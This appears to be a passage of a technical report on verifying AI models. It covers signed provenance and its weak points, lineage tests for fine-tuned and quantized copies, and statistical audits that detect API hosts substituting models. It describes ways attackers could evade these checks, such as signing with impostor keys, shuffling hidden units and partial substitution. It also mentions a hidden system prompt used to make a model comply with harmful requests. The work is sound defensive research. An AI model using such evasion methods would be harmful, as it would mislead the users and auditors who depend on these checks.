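For large language models, signed provenance is still mostly a proposal. The existing build services Google suggested are for training that needs no GPUs or similar processors, which excludes nearly every model people would want to verify. In September 2025, CoSAI still described signed provenance as a future feature of the OpenSSF library. Someone who controlled the training system could also make it sign a false record, and Google's case for model signing explicitly assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

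### Knowing whose signature to expect

An attacker could change Alder's template, write a new manifest to match, and sign it with their own key. The signature would match the manifest, and the manifest would match the files, but the key would not be the developer's.

In Red Hat's walk-through, the reader downloads IBM's Granite model, signs it with a personal login and then verifies it. The check succeeds because the verification command specifies that same login. This shows that the files haven't changed since the reader signed them, but it doesn't show that IBM released them.

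To verify a signed weight file, the user has to supply a key, a certificate or an identity obtained from somewhere other than the signature file. The verification program can't rely on the signer's name or key in that file, because an attacker can put their own there. Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation says that signing can use default settings but verification cannot, since "there are no sensible defaults".

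IBM's instructions give users the email address and login provider that Sigstore needs. The address is at ibm.com, and IBM runs the provider that confirms it. The provider matters as much as the address because anyone can claim an ibm.com address, so the claim is only as reliable as the provider's check.

In NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the user downloads the model, its signature and the certificate for checking that signature from NGC, the company's model hub. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace all three, so a first-time user has about the same protection as someone who checks the file against a digest on the download page. The certificate protects users who saved it before the attack, or who obtained the model from somewhere other than NGC.

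The expected signer is not always the model's developer. NVIDIA's NGC catalog shows a "signed" badge on its copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes how to check a version of that model against NVIDIA's certificate. Passing the check shows that NVIDIA published the files, but users have to trust NVIDIA that they match what Meta released.

An impostor can produce a valid signature without breaking any cryptography. The makers of the fake Privacy Filter repository, for example, could have signed their files with a plausible-looking account and added instructions for checking the signature. Users who followed those instructions would have seen a success message. Establishing which identity to expect is therefore the weakest step in the process, because users cannot confirm from the file alone that a particular account belongs to the company.

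Under CoSAI's approach, each organisation keeps a list of signers it trusts and checks the signer against that list before looking at the files. One careful employee can then find a signer's correct identity once for all their colleagues, ideally from more than one source. Individuals who download a model from an unfamiliar developer have no such list.

Kliukovkin notes that someone who controls the storage can still pass a check of the signer by substituting another file that Alder signed, such as a different model or an older release, perhaps one with a known flaw. He therefore proposes that users specify the model's name and, where available, its version, as well as the signer. His design leaves open how to make sure that a signed version is current.

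### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models on NGC since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. Google described version 1.0 of the signing software as stable, but the package's listing still classified version 1.1.1, from October 2025, as an alpha release.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, signs each model during upload using the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checks the signature and displays the result. Authors upload their models as before. The case study lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but it gives details only of this experiment.

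Automatic signing would greatly increase the number of signed models, but it changes whom users have to trust. Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model only if the developer signs before uploading and users learn the expected identity from somewhere other than the distributor, although CoSAI claims that it eliminates this risk completely. If attackers took over a hub that confirms identities and signs on its authors' behalf, they could sign a doctored model in any author's name. The public log would record the signing, but the author would have to notice it. Re-registered account names, which Saraf and Balassiano exploited on Hugging Face, could also let a new owner sign as the previous one if the new owner inherited the old signing identity.

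Hugging Face has long let authors sign their commits, the individual changes they make to a repository, with a personal key, and the site marks those commits as verified. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys. The researchers could find few of the keys elsewhere, so they had to rely on the site's own label to decide which signatures were valid. A user who relies on that label has to trust Hugging Face, which a signature should make unnecessary.

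In June 2026, Hugging Face began letting developers publish from automated build systems without storing a secret token. This lowers the risk that someone will steal a token and upload files under the developer's name. But the system proves the publisher's identity only to Hugging Face, and people who download the model get no signature to check. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists no model-signing feature for late May and June.

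Nobody appears to have published the share of popular models that carry an OMS signature. The 2023 figure is a poor substitute because it is more than three years old, concerns commit signatures, and counts obscure repositories equally with popular ones. The share outside NGC is probably still small, given that the best-documented examples are one company's model family and a prototype.

Checking a signature is no more automatic than signing. In July 2026, Kliukovkin wrote that verification on model-serving platforms was still manual. Under NVIDIA's instructions for its own model-serving software, the user downloads the signature and certificate and runs the check by hand. The closest he found to an automatic check is an add-on from the Sigstore project, which Red Hat also distributes. It verifies models before they start, but only in the parts of a cluster that an administrator has marked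 for checking. Kliukovkin's own proposal, then still under review, would build verification into KServe's download step.

### Objections to signing

Anyone who steals Alder's long-term private key can sign whatever they like until Alder discovers the theft and persuades users to stop trusting the key. Short-lived certificates reduce this risk, but a thief can target Alder's login account instead. Alder can then use the log to find out what the thief signed, but that won't help anyone who has already installed a doctored model.

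A more serious objection is that users accustomed to unsigned models will not be suspicious of a missing signature, so an attacker who can replace a model can also delete its signature. Kliukovkin addresses this by making the check mandatory on the user's side, so that the server does not start if the signature is missing or the verifier crashes. He accepts that an attacker could then shut the service down by deleting the signature. His design also has a warning-only mode for temporary use while an organisation adopts signing, which he says provides no security. The mandatory check is realistic for a company that runs a few models from developers who sign, but a public hub that applied it would probably have to reject most of its catalogue.

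The size of model files is a weaker objection to verifying them. Models can run to hundreds of gigabytes, and the verifier has to read every byte. Kliukovkin timed this on one cloud server with a 140 GB artifact, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights at 16-bit precision. The download took 37 minutes. Hashing the files afterwards brought the total to 57 minutes, an increase of 53%, because the server had to read everything back from disk. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time, because the processor could hash faster than the data came in. He did not time the signature check, but the time it takes doesn't depend on the model's size.

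Models also change after release. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that conventional signing suits them badly because developers fine-tune them repeatedly and some systems combine several models and add-ons while running. A manifest helps when only some files change. If Alder revises only the template, it only has to rehash that file and sign a new manifest, because the digests of the three large shards stay the same. But if someone else fine-tunes or quantizes the weights, Alder's signature doesn't cover the result, and Liu and Tsai point out that many people run the quantized file.

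The verifier checks the files only once, before the model loads, so another program with access to the same storage could alter them after the check. Kliukovkin's design gives the model server read-only access to the files, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. When only the server program restarts, it loads the files again without a new check.

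## How can a quantized or fine-tuned copy be traced to its original?

Anyone who has the original weights and the exact settings can repeat a quantization and check that it produces the same file. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat, so users of a fine-tuned copy depend mostly on signed statements from its maker. Statistical tests can show that a copy descends from a particular model, but they reveal little about what its maker changed.

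Like quantization, fine-tuning a model or merging its weights with those of other models gives it a different digest from the original's, even when done honestly.

In *modelDNA*, a report on their tool for detecting lineage, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe GGUF files as a large fraction of what people download. Model authors can name a base model in a Hugging Face repository's metadata, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. An earlier survey they cite found no documented parent for more than 60% of the hub's models.

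### Signing each change

Each party that changes a model can sign a statement giving the operation it performed and the digests of its input and output. CoSAI recommends a new signature after every fine-tuning, distillation or quantization. C2PA is the group behind a standard for recording the origin of photos and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* has the record for a fine-tuned model list the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as "ingredients".

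Suppose a fictional company, Birch, fine-tunes Alder's model on legal questions, and a volunteer, Cedar, quantizes Birch's version. Alder's signed release has the overall digest 4d20c7f1.

| Signer | Input digest | Operation | Output digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 4d20c7f1 (model), 90be135a (dataset) | fine-tune | b83f6e02 |
| Cedar | b83f6e02 | quantize to 4 bits | 16a95dc4 |

A user who downloads Cedar's file hashes it and gets 16a95dc4, which matches the output hash in Cedar's statement. The input hash in that statement matches Birch's output hash, and Birch's input hash matches the hash of Alder's release. If the signatures are valid and the user knows whose signatures to expect, the chain from Cedar's file back to Alder's release is complete.

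The digests show which files the statements refer to, but users must trust each signer that the stated operation turned one file into the other. Cedar could fine-tune Birch's model to recommend a particular law firm, quantize the result, and still write "quantize to 4 bits". Every digest and signature would match. Birch could list one dataset and also train on another. A volunteer might also convert the January release by mistake and copy the March digest from the download page instead of hashing the file they used.

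CoSAI expects users to withdraw trust from a signer who makes a false claim, but someone has to discover that it's false first. The chain also breaks wherever a party doesn't sign. If Birch hadn't published a statement, Cedar could still identify Birch's file by its digest, but nobody would have vouched for where it came from.

Developers can distribute a fine-tune as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only alongside its base model. The base file doesn't change, so users can still check it against Alder's signature, and only the adapter needs a new record.

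### Repeating the conversion

A false statement about quantization is easy to expose if other people can repeat the work. They take the input that Cedar named, run the same operation and compare digests. A match shows that Cedar's file is what the stated operation produces, whether or not anyone trusts Cedar. For this to work, Cedar has to publish everything that affects the output:

- the input files, identified by digest
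- the conversion program and its version, including the libraries it uses
- the precision chosen for each part of the model, since a "4-bit" file often keeps some parts at higher precision
- any sample text that the program used to decide how to round, and the order in which it read the text
- the random seed, if the method uses one, and the type of processor
- the tokenizer, template, dates and other metadata written into the file

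Small differences in software can change the quantized weights. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.09 falls exactly halfway between codes 4 and 5, so programs that break ties differently will store different codes. The layout can also differ. Bin Adil and Aamir found that the usual GGUF converter reorders some rows of the attention weights in Llama-type models, so they had to undo the reordering before comparing a copy with its parent.

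If the digests differ, a checker can unpack both files and see which weights differ. A few differences in weights whose original values were almost halfway between two quantization levels would suggest a difference in arithmetic. But tolerating unexplained differences could let a small malicious edit go unnoticed, so it is better to adjust the settings until the files match exactly.

Most users of quantized copies won't do this themselves, because they would need the 16-bit original, which is about four times the size of a 4-bit copy. One independent checker could do it for everyone and sign a statement that the conversion produced the same digest. Cedar would then need that checker's help to deceive users. An exact match shows only that the conversion was faithful, but an attacker can design a model whose harmful behaviour appears after faithful quantization.

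Merges are repeatable if the author publishes the recipe, although some methods discard changes at random, so repeating them also requires the random seed. Fine-tuning is usually not repeatable, because the data may be private and the computation expensive. Processors working in parallel can also add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences build up over thousands of training steps, so even someone who follows the same procedure may get a different file.

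### Comparing weights

When nobody can repeat the quantization or fine-tuning, a lineage test can at least check whether two models are related. The test needs a baseline of how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the correlation for days until someone compared it with the scores for unrelated pairs, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

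*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with an exact false-positive rate. The null hypothesis is that two models began training from independent random weights, so models trained on the same data from different random starts count as independent.

The test relies on the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units. Each layer has thousands of these units (14,336 in Llama 3.1-8B), and each unit has its own row of weights. A different random start would leave similar units in different positions, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the rows but leaves them in place. For each layer, the tester does the following:

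1. Compute the cosine similarity between every row in one model and every row in the other.
2. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation: r = 1 − 6Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of rows and π(i) is the partner of row i.
4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that high between independent models.

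With five rows, the pairing 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 gives r = 0.9, while the pairing 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 gives −0.3. With thousands of rows, even a modest correlation would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The tester then combines the p-values from all the layers into one.

If two models are independent, every pairing of their hidden units is equally likely, so a tester who sets a threshold of 1% will wrongly flag 1% of independent model pairs. This holds if at least one of the two models was trained with a method that treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. A developer can confirm this for its own model without trusting the maker of the other one.

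Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store normally. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (units of text) after being copied from its parent, equal to 37.5% of the parent's own training. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights and applied four versions of the test at four stages of training. Only one of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

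A cheat can defeat the basic test by shuffling a model's hidden units, which leaves its answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version. Each hidden unit in these models draws on two weight matrices, and the cheat has to shuffle both in the same way to preserve the answers. The second version pairs the two models' units separately for each matrix and checks whether the two pairings agree, as they do for related models however the units are shuffled. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but it also identified all 69 related pairs, and its p-values for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

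Bin Adil and Aamir's tool unpacks a sample of a quantized copy's weights and compares it with the same positions in the candidate parent. In one example, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool read only 149 MB of the 4.4 GB file. On a benchmark made up mostly of fine-tuned models, it identified all 13 parents and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. Because the sample is small, a tool that missed a fifth of derived models on average would still identify all 13 parents about 5% of the time.

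### Comparing outputs

If the suspect model is behind an API, the tester can see only its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this case. The tester sends random prompts to the suspect, a candidate parent and a set of control models that are not the suspect's ancestors, then records how often the next token from the candidate and from each control matches the suspect's. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the candidate only if the candidate matches it more often than every control does, by a statistically significant margin.

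Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is nearly eight standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance, though a half-point gap could easily be.

This null hypothesis is weaker than independent training. The 5% significance level limits errors from an unlucky choice of prompts, but it does not cover errors from independent models that are alike because they learned from similar data. The researchers had to measure those errors on real models, using two benchmarks with more than 600 models of up to four billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real links. With more prompts, the test found more links, but a larger share of them were false because it began to pick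 up weaker resemblances between unrelated models.

The test's reliability depends heavily on the choice of controls. When the researchers drew only four controls at random from the more varied benchmark, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real. A medical model needs other medical models as controls, because any two of them may agree with each other more than with a general model. The researchers also assumed that the suspect model's maker wasn't trying to evade the test.

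Comparing outputs can give the wrong answer even when no one has tried to disguise a copy. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's next-word predictions were closer to those of two independently trained models than to those of CodeLlama, which is derived from Llama 2.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. A model predicts examples it saw late in training slightly better than earlier ones, and a fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern. If the developer shuffled its data, an independent model would show the pattern only by chance, so the test gives exact p-values even when the two models were trained on similar data. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. But the tester needs the developer's training order, which most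 developers keep private. The researchers suggest that developers disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

The test also found an apparent error in a developer's own records. The documentation for one Pythia model lists its training data as the deduplicated version, but what the model memorized matches the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). A developer could sign a record like this without knowing it was wrong.

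### Descent does not verify the changes

These tests detect a relationship despite later changes, so they are poor at revealing what those changes were. If Cedar secretly fine-tuned Birch's model before quantizing it, a lineage test would still correctly show that the result descends from Birch's model and from Alder's.

The test by Zhu and colleagues also can't distinguish a parent from a sibling. It would find a link to Alder's March release even if Cedar had converted the January one, as long as both releases came from the same training run. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) proposes a finer comparison that splits each weight matrix into strengths and directions. The strengths separate model families, and the directions help distinguish close relatives.

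Small changes to the weights are especially hard to classify. Bin Adil and Aamir report that rounding weights to 4 bits or fewer changes them about as much as light fine-tuning does, so their tool labels such copies as fine-tunes and warns that they may only be quantized. The tool also made the opposite mistake when it classified a fine-tune of Llama 2 as only a change of number format because the weights had barely changed. A user checking that copy for extra training would have missed it.

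For merges, a tester can check part of the declared recipe. Most merges are close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the tester can look for the proportions that best reproduce the merged model. Monarch-7B's published proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But their tool did not certify the model as a merge, because the recipe left too much of the difference unexplained. The tester also has to know the possible parents. When the true parent of another model was missing from the list, the calculation attributed 44% of that model to a grandparent.

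### Imitations that inherit no weights

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the answers of another model, the teacher. If the student starts from its own random weights, it inherits none from the teacher, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no test of weights can detect that one was distilled from the other. The null hypothesis that Zhu and colleagues use defines such a student as independent of its teacher.

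Comparing weights is useful when a supplier passes off an imitation of a model as a converted copy. If Cedar trained a model on the answers of Alder's model and offered it as a 4-bit copy, the comparison would find no relation between the two models' weights. Cedar would probably have saved effort by fine-tuning a small open-weight model, which the test could then identify as the parent.

Claims about distillation, such as Cedar's statement that a model learned from Alder's or Alder's complaint that it did so without permission, are harder to verify. A student's answers may resemble its teacher's, but a model that learned from similar data may also give similar answers. Two companies could train on the same collection of Alder's answers from the web without either setting out to copy Alder.

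The training-order test might help in principle, because a student that learned from Alder's answers is not independent of Alder's training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues had two methods that could link text to the model that wrote it. One needed several hundred thousand tokens, and the other needed only a few hundred but required retraining copies of the model on reshuffled data. With a student, the trace would also have to carry over from the teacher's text into the student's own answers. The success rate for fine-tuned copies is little evidence either way, because those copies inherit the weights directly.

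A signed record could list the teacher's answers as training data, with their digest. The digest would identify the text that Cedar says it used, but someone would still have to show that Alder's model wrote it.

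## Can a customer tell from the answers which model an API serves?

A customer with a trustworthy reference can usually detect an endpoint that answers every request with a clearly different model. A lightly quantized copy of the right model, or a substitute that handles only a small share of requests, is much harder to detect. Tests sensitive enough to catch such cases also tend to flag honest hosts, because a harmless change such as an added system prompt also alters the answers.

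### Asking the model its name

A customer can ask the endpoint which model it is, but a model cannot inspect the files it runs from. Its answer comes from its training, in which developers often teach it to give its own name, and from any instructions the host has added.

Cai and colleagues asked four open-weight models and 8-bit copies of them identity questions, 500 times each. The answers gave only the model family and the developer. When asked about size or precision, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and often refused or made up a figure. If a host replaced a 70-billion-parameter Llama with an 8-billion-parameter one, the model would therefore still answer "Llama".

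A host can also change the name a model gives for itself. The researchers told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models in a system prompt that they were Llama, made by Meta. The models mostly repeated this, although some occasionally contradicted it.

### The hypothesis

A statistical test ignores what a model claims about itself and compares its answers with the reference model's. With P for the reference model's output distribution and Q for the API's, the null hypothesis is:

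H₀: Q(y|x) = P(y|x) for every answer y and every prompt x that the auditor might send.

The auditor limits false positives by picking a significance level, usually 5%. The test's power is the probability of flagging an endpoint when H₀ is false. Power depends on how many answers the auditor collects, how different the two models are, and how the test compares the answers.

Comparing answers is difficult because so many are possible. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so two samples of 50-token answers may have no answer in common even if the same model wrote both. A useful test therefore has to measure partial similarity.

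### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues measure the difference between two sets of answers with a statistic called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or squared MMD:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two independent answers from the reference model, z and z′ are two from the API, and E is the average over many such pairs. The kernel k scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are.

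Suppose a prompt asks for a colour. The reference model answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the API gives each answer half the time. Let the kernel k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two API answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an API answer with probability 0.5 too. The squared MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the API also had an 80–20 split, the squared MMD would be 0.

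For longer answers, Gao and colleagues use the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is a token, "The river flows north" and "The river runs north" match at three of four positions. A kernel that counted only identical answers would give this pair zero.

The Hamming kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in which tokens appear together. If one model's outputs were split evenly between "good morning" and "bad evening", and another's between "good evening" and "bad morning", the squared MMD between them would be zero. The researchers accept this because the changes they care about usually affect the token counts.

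The estimated distance is rarely exactly zero even when both samples come from the same model, so the auditor needs to know how large it could be by chance. A permutation test provides this:

1. Collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the API, and the same number from the reference model.
2. Calculate the squared MMD between the two sets.
3. Pool the answers, divide them at random into two new sets, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
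4. Flag the endpoint if fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a distance as large as the real one.

With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power to detect quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%. In one set of simulations with Llama 3.1-8B as the reference, it detected two unrelated models in every trial, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in 75% of trials, and the previous release of the 8-billion-parameter model in 76%.

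The test can also detect fine-tuning. More than half the time, it distinguished the original Llama 3-8B from a copy trained for only 42 steps on programming examples, even though the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

### The rank-based uniformity test

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) check how typical each API answer would be for the reference model. The auditor needs only one text answer per prompt from the API, and the prompts can be ordinary user questions. But the auditor must run the reference model locally, because the test uses its next-token probabilities.

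To score an answer, the auditor has the reference model rank every token in its vocabulary at each position, from most to least likely to come next. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so less predictable answers score higher.

The auditor also generates many local answers to the same prompt, scores them, and finds the API answer's rank among them. If 30 of 100 local answers score lower, the rank is 0.30. The rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the API runs the reference model, but ranks tend to bunch together if it runs a substitute.

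The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly n ranks are spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

Here r_i is the i-th smallest rank. With five prompts, the evenly spaced ranks 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give the lowest possible value, 0.017. The ranks 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.56, which is high enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

Zhu and colleagues report that their test had more power than the MMD test to detect quantized, fine-tuned and replaced models, as well as a hidden system prompt that made a model comply with harmful requests. Later comparisons by other teams are less favourable to the test.

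### Matching an endpoint against known models

An equality test can show that an endpoint differs from the advertised model, but not what it runs instead. LLMmap, the program used in the CISPA audit of shadow APIs, looks for the closest match on a list of known models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *AgentProv* that it classifies 42 model versions from the answers to eight queries.

If the true model is not on the list, the closest match is bound to be wrong. This probably happened with the two shadow endpoints that LLMmap matched to GLM-4-9B. A match with a different listed model is therefore better evidence that the endpoint isn't running the advertised model than evidence of which model it is running. The unlisted model could also be closest to the advertised one, in which case the endpoint would pass. An auditor can reduce the problem by setting a minimum similarity and reporting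 anything below it as unknown.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) identifies models from one-word answers. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

Bruckner used ten such questions, about numbers, letters, words, colours, animals, cities and a coin flip. He asked 165 models each question in four languages, up to 30 times. The survey cost $34.44. He measured the difference between two models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they give the same answers equally often and 1 if they have no answers in common. For a single question in one language, the median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

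An endpoint fails the test if its divergence exceeds a cut-off chosen by the auditor. With all 40 combinations of question and language, one cut-off wrongly failed 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly passed 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, both error rates were 10.6%. These rates are good for so little text but too high to support an accusation, especially if cheating is rare.

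The test also did worse when the reference answers came from a different host. The chance that a random impostor was further from the reference than a random genuine endpoint fell from 97% to 88%. In 10 of 34 cases, two hosts offering the same model differed by more than Bruckner's limit, which was the fifth percentile of distances between distinct models. This shows only that the two hosts differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of distinct models, not that they differed more than two distinct models typically do, as Bruckner describes them.

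Bruckner excluded models that reason before every answer, because their one-word replies don't come directly from a single prediction. The test therefore does not cover some developers' leading models.

### Quantized copies

Cai and colleagues tried several other software methods for detecting quantized copies, mostly without success. They made 8-bit copies of four open-weight models in two formats, then trained classifiers on 10,000 texts from each version to distinguish the original from the copy. On new texts, the classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had distinguished between different models about 98% of the time.

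Benchmark scores were little better as evidence. Llama 3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. A customer could not confidently attribute a gap that small to quantization. The loss is sometimes larger, as when the smaller Llama 3-8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% in mathematics.

Some APIs return the log probability of each token along with the text. These values are a much stronger signal, since even rounding the weights changes them. But Cai and colleagues found that the log probabilities from a single model also varied with the serving software version and processor type, even in a controlled set-up. A commercial host processes many customers' requests together, which may add more variation. Four of the 11 providers on the researchers' March 2025 list returned no log probabilities.

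Switching off the randomness does not give an exact comparison either. The researchers asked several hosts and their own machine to choose the most likely token every time. For two small models, the answers never matched exactly over 100 questions. Stricter comparisons are possible if a host cooperates by sharing its random seed.

### When only some requests go to a substitute

Suppose a host sends a fraction r of requests to a substitute. If R is the substitute's distribution, the customer receives answers from a mixture:

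Q = (1 − r)P + rR

Subtracting P gives Q − P = r(R − P), so the difference from the reference shrinks by a factor of r. The squared MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks by r²:

MMD²(P, Q) = r² × MMD²(P, R)

If the substitute in the colour example is the model that answers "red" half the time, and it handles 20% of requests, the API answers "red" 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of the time. The squared MMD is then 0.06² + 0.06² = 0.0072, which is 4% of the 0.18 for full substitution.

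The random error in the estimated squared MMD falls roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so an auditor needs about 25 times as many answers to detect a signal 4% as large. An audit that needed 250 requests to detect full substitution would need about 6,250 at r = 0.2 and 25,000 at r = 0.1.

Cai and colleagues measured this loss by mixing answers from large Llama models with answers from their 8-bit copies. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, so it flagged the dishonest host no more often than an honest one. An 8-bit copy is close to the original, and a less similar substitute would be easier to detect if it supplied the same share of answers.

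#### IRIS

If the substitute sometimes gives answers that the genuine model would almost never give, the auditor can look for those answers instead of a small shift in the average. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* proves that, under favourable conditions, the number of requests needed for the audit then grows with 1/r instead of 1/r², where r is the share of requests answered by the substitute. Halving r therefore doubles the number of requests needed instead of quadrupling it.

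The paper's test, IRIS, prompts the endpoint for short random strings, such as eight random digits. A classifier uses 179 features of each string, including how often each symbol appears and which symbols follow one another, to estimate the probability that the reference model generated it. Strings with a very low probability count as "tells".

Before the audit, the auditor measures how often the reference model and each likely substitute produce tells. Suppose the rate is 2% for the reference and 60% for the substitute. If the host uses the substitute for 20% of requests, the expected rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 60% = 13.6%. An auditor who sends 80 requests should then see about 11 tells, compared with one or two from an honest host.

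If f is the observed rate of tells, the auditor can also estimate the share of substituted requests as (f − a)/(q − a), which in this example is 11.6/58, or 20%. If the auditor doesn't know which model was substituted, and so doesn't know its rate q, setting q to its maximum of 100% gives a lower bound on the share, here about 12%.

The researchers simulated dishonest hosts by mixing real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. For 218 of the 272 possible pairs of advertised model and substitute, IRIS used 80 requests and detected the substitution 85% of the time when 30% of answers came from the substitute, while falsely flagging 1.7% of honest batches. Its estimates of the share of substituted answers were off by about four percentage points on average. When the substitute was missing from the library, IRIS still detected 78% of cases.

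The researchers left out the other 54 pairs because the models' strings were too hard to distinguish. Many of these pairs were close relatives, which include some of the substitutes a cost-cutting host would be most likely to choose. The number of requests also still grows as 1/r² in the version of the test with a firm limit on false alarms. The slower growth appeared in a separate measurement of how well the scores ranked honest and dishonest batches, which took about 64 requests at 5% substitution and 16 at 20%.

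IRIS uses a small trial on known models to set the number of requests, so an auditor can find out before testing a host whether a particular substitution is detectable at a reasonable cost.

#### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* also looks for individual odd answers, but in replies to ordinary questions. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each answer is. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For an answer of L tokens, the score is:

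z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprisal of the token at position t, and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of surprisal at that position when the model itself chooses the token. A typical answer scores near zero. An answer whose surprisals add up to 180, with an expected total of 150 and variances that add up to 100, has z = (180 − 150)/√100 = 3.

An honest host might use a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, which would raise every score. The test therefore tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the batch's total score closest to zero. This removes a shift that affects all the answers, but the few that come from another model still stand out. The test then counts the answers with z above 3.

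The auditor sets the limit on that count by simulating honest hosts with 16 to 19 configurations, including different temperatures, repetition penalties, an added system prompt and lower precision. The limit is high enough that none of the simulated hosts would fail more than 5% of the time. In the four main set-ups, it was between five and eight odd answers out of 200. The null hypothesis is now that Q equals the distribution for some configuration on the list, rather than a single reference distribution.

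The test's results depend on the list of configurations and on fitting the temperature. When the researchers removed the repetition penalties from the list, the test flagged the developer's own Qwen endpoint in 26.9% of simulated audits with short answers. Without fitting the temperature, the test detected nothing in three of the four set-ups.

The previous release of the same model was hard to detect in short answers, even when a third-party host served it. When 10% of the short answers came from that release, the test detected the substitution 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% of the time with 400. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took up to eight minutes on one processor.

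Under the same broad definition of an honest host, the adapted rank test, like the MMD test, never detected 10% substitution in the trials with short answers. The winning test and the comparison both come from TokenRhythm, so an independent replication would be valuable. The result is still plausible, because raising the threshold to allow for every reasonable configuration makes both older tests much less sensitive. Zhu and colleagues found their rank test fairly robust to partial substitution, but they compared the API with a single configuration.

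### False alarms from system prompts

To check whether hosts had added system prompts, Wang and colleagues compared the input token counts that 75 OpenRouter endpoints reported with the counts the official template should produce. The counts differed in 44% of cases.

They then tested whether adding a system prompt could make an honest host look dishonest. They ran five small open-weight models, with their weights unchanged, under each of three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. Because the weights were unchanged, any flag in these 15 trials was a false alarm about the model's identity.

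| Test | False alarms in 15 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test | 10 | 67% |
| Rank test | 8 | 53% |
| LLMmap, adapted as an equality test | 3 | 20% |
| AgentProv | 1 | 7% |

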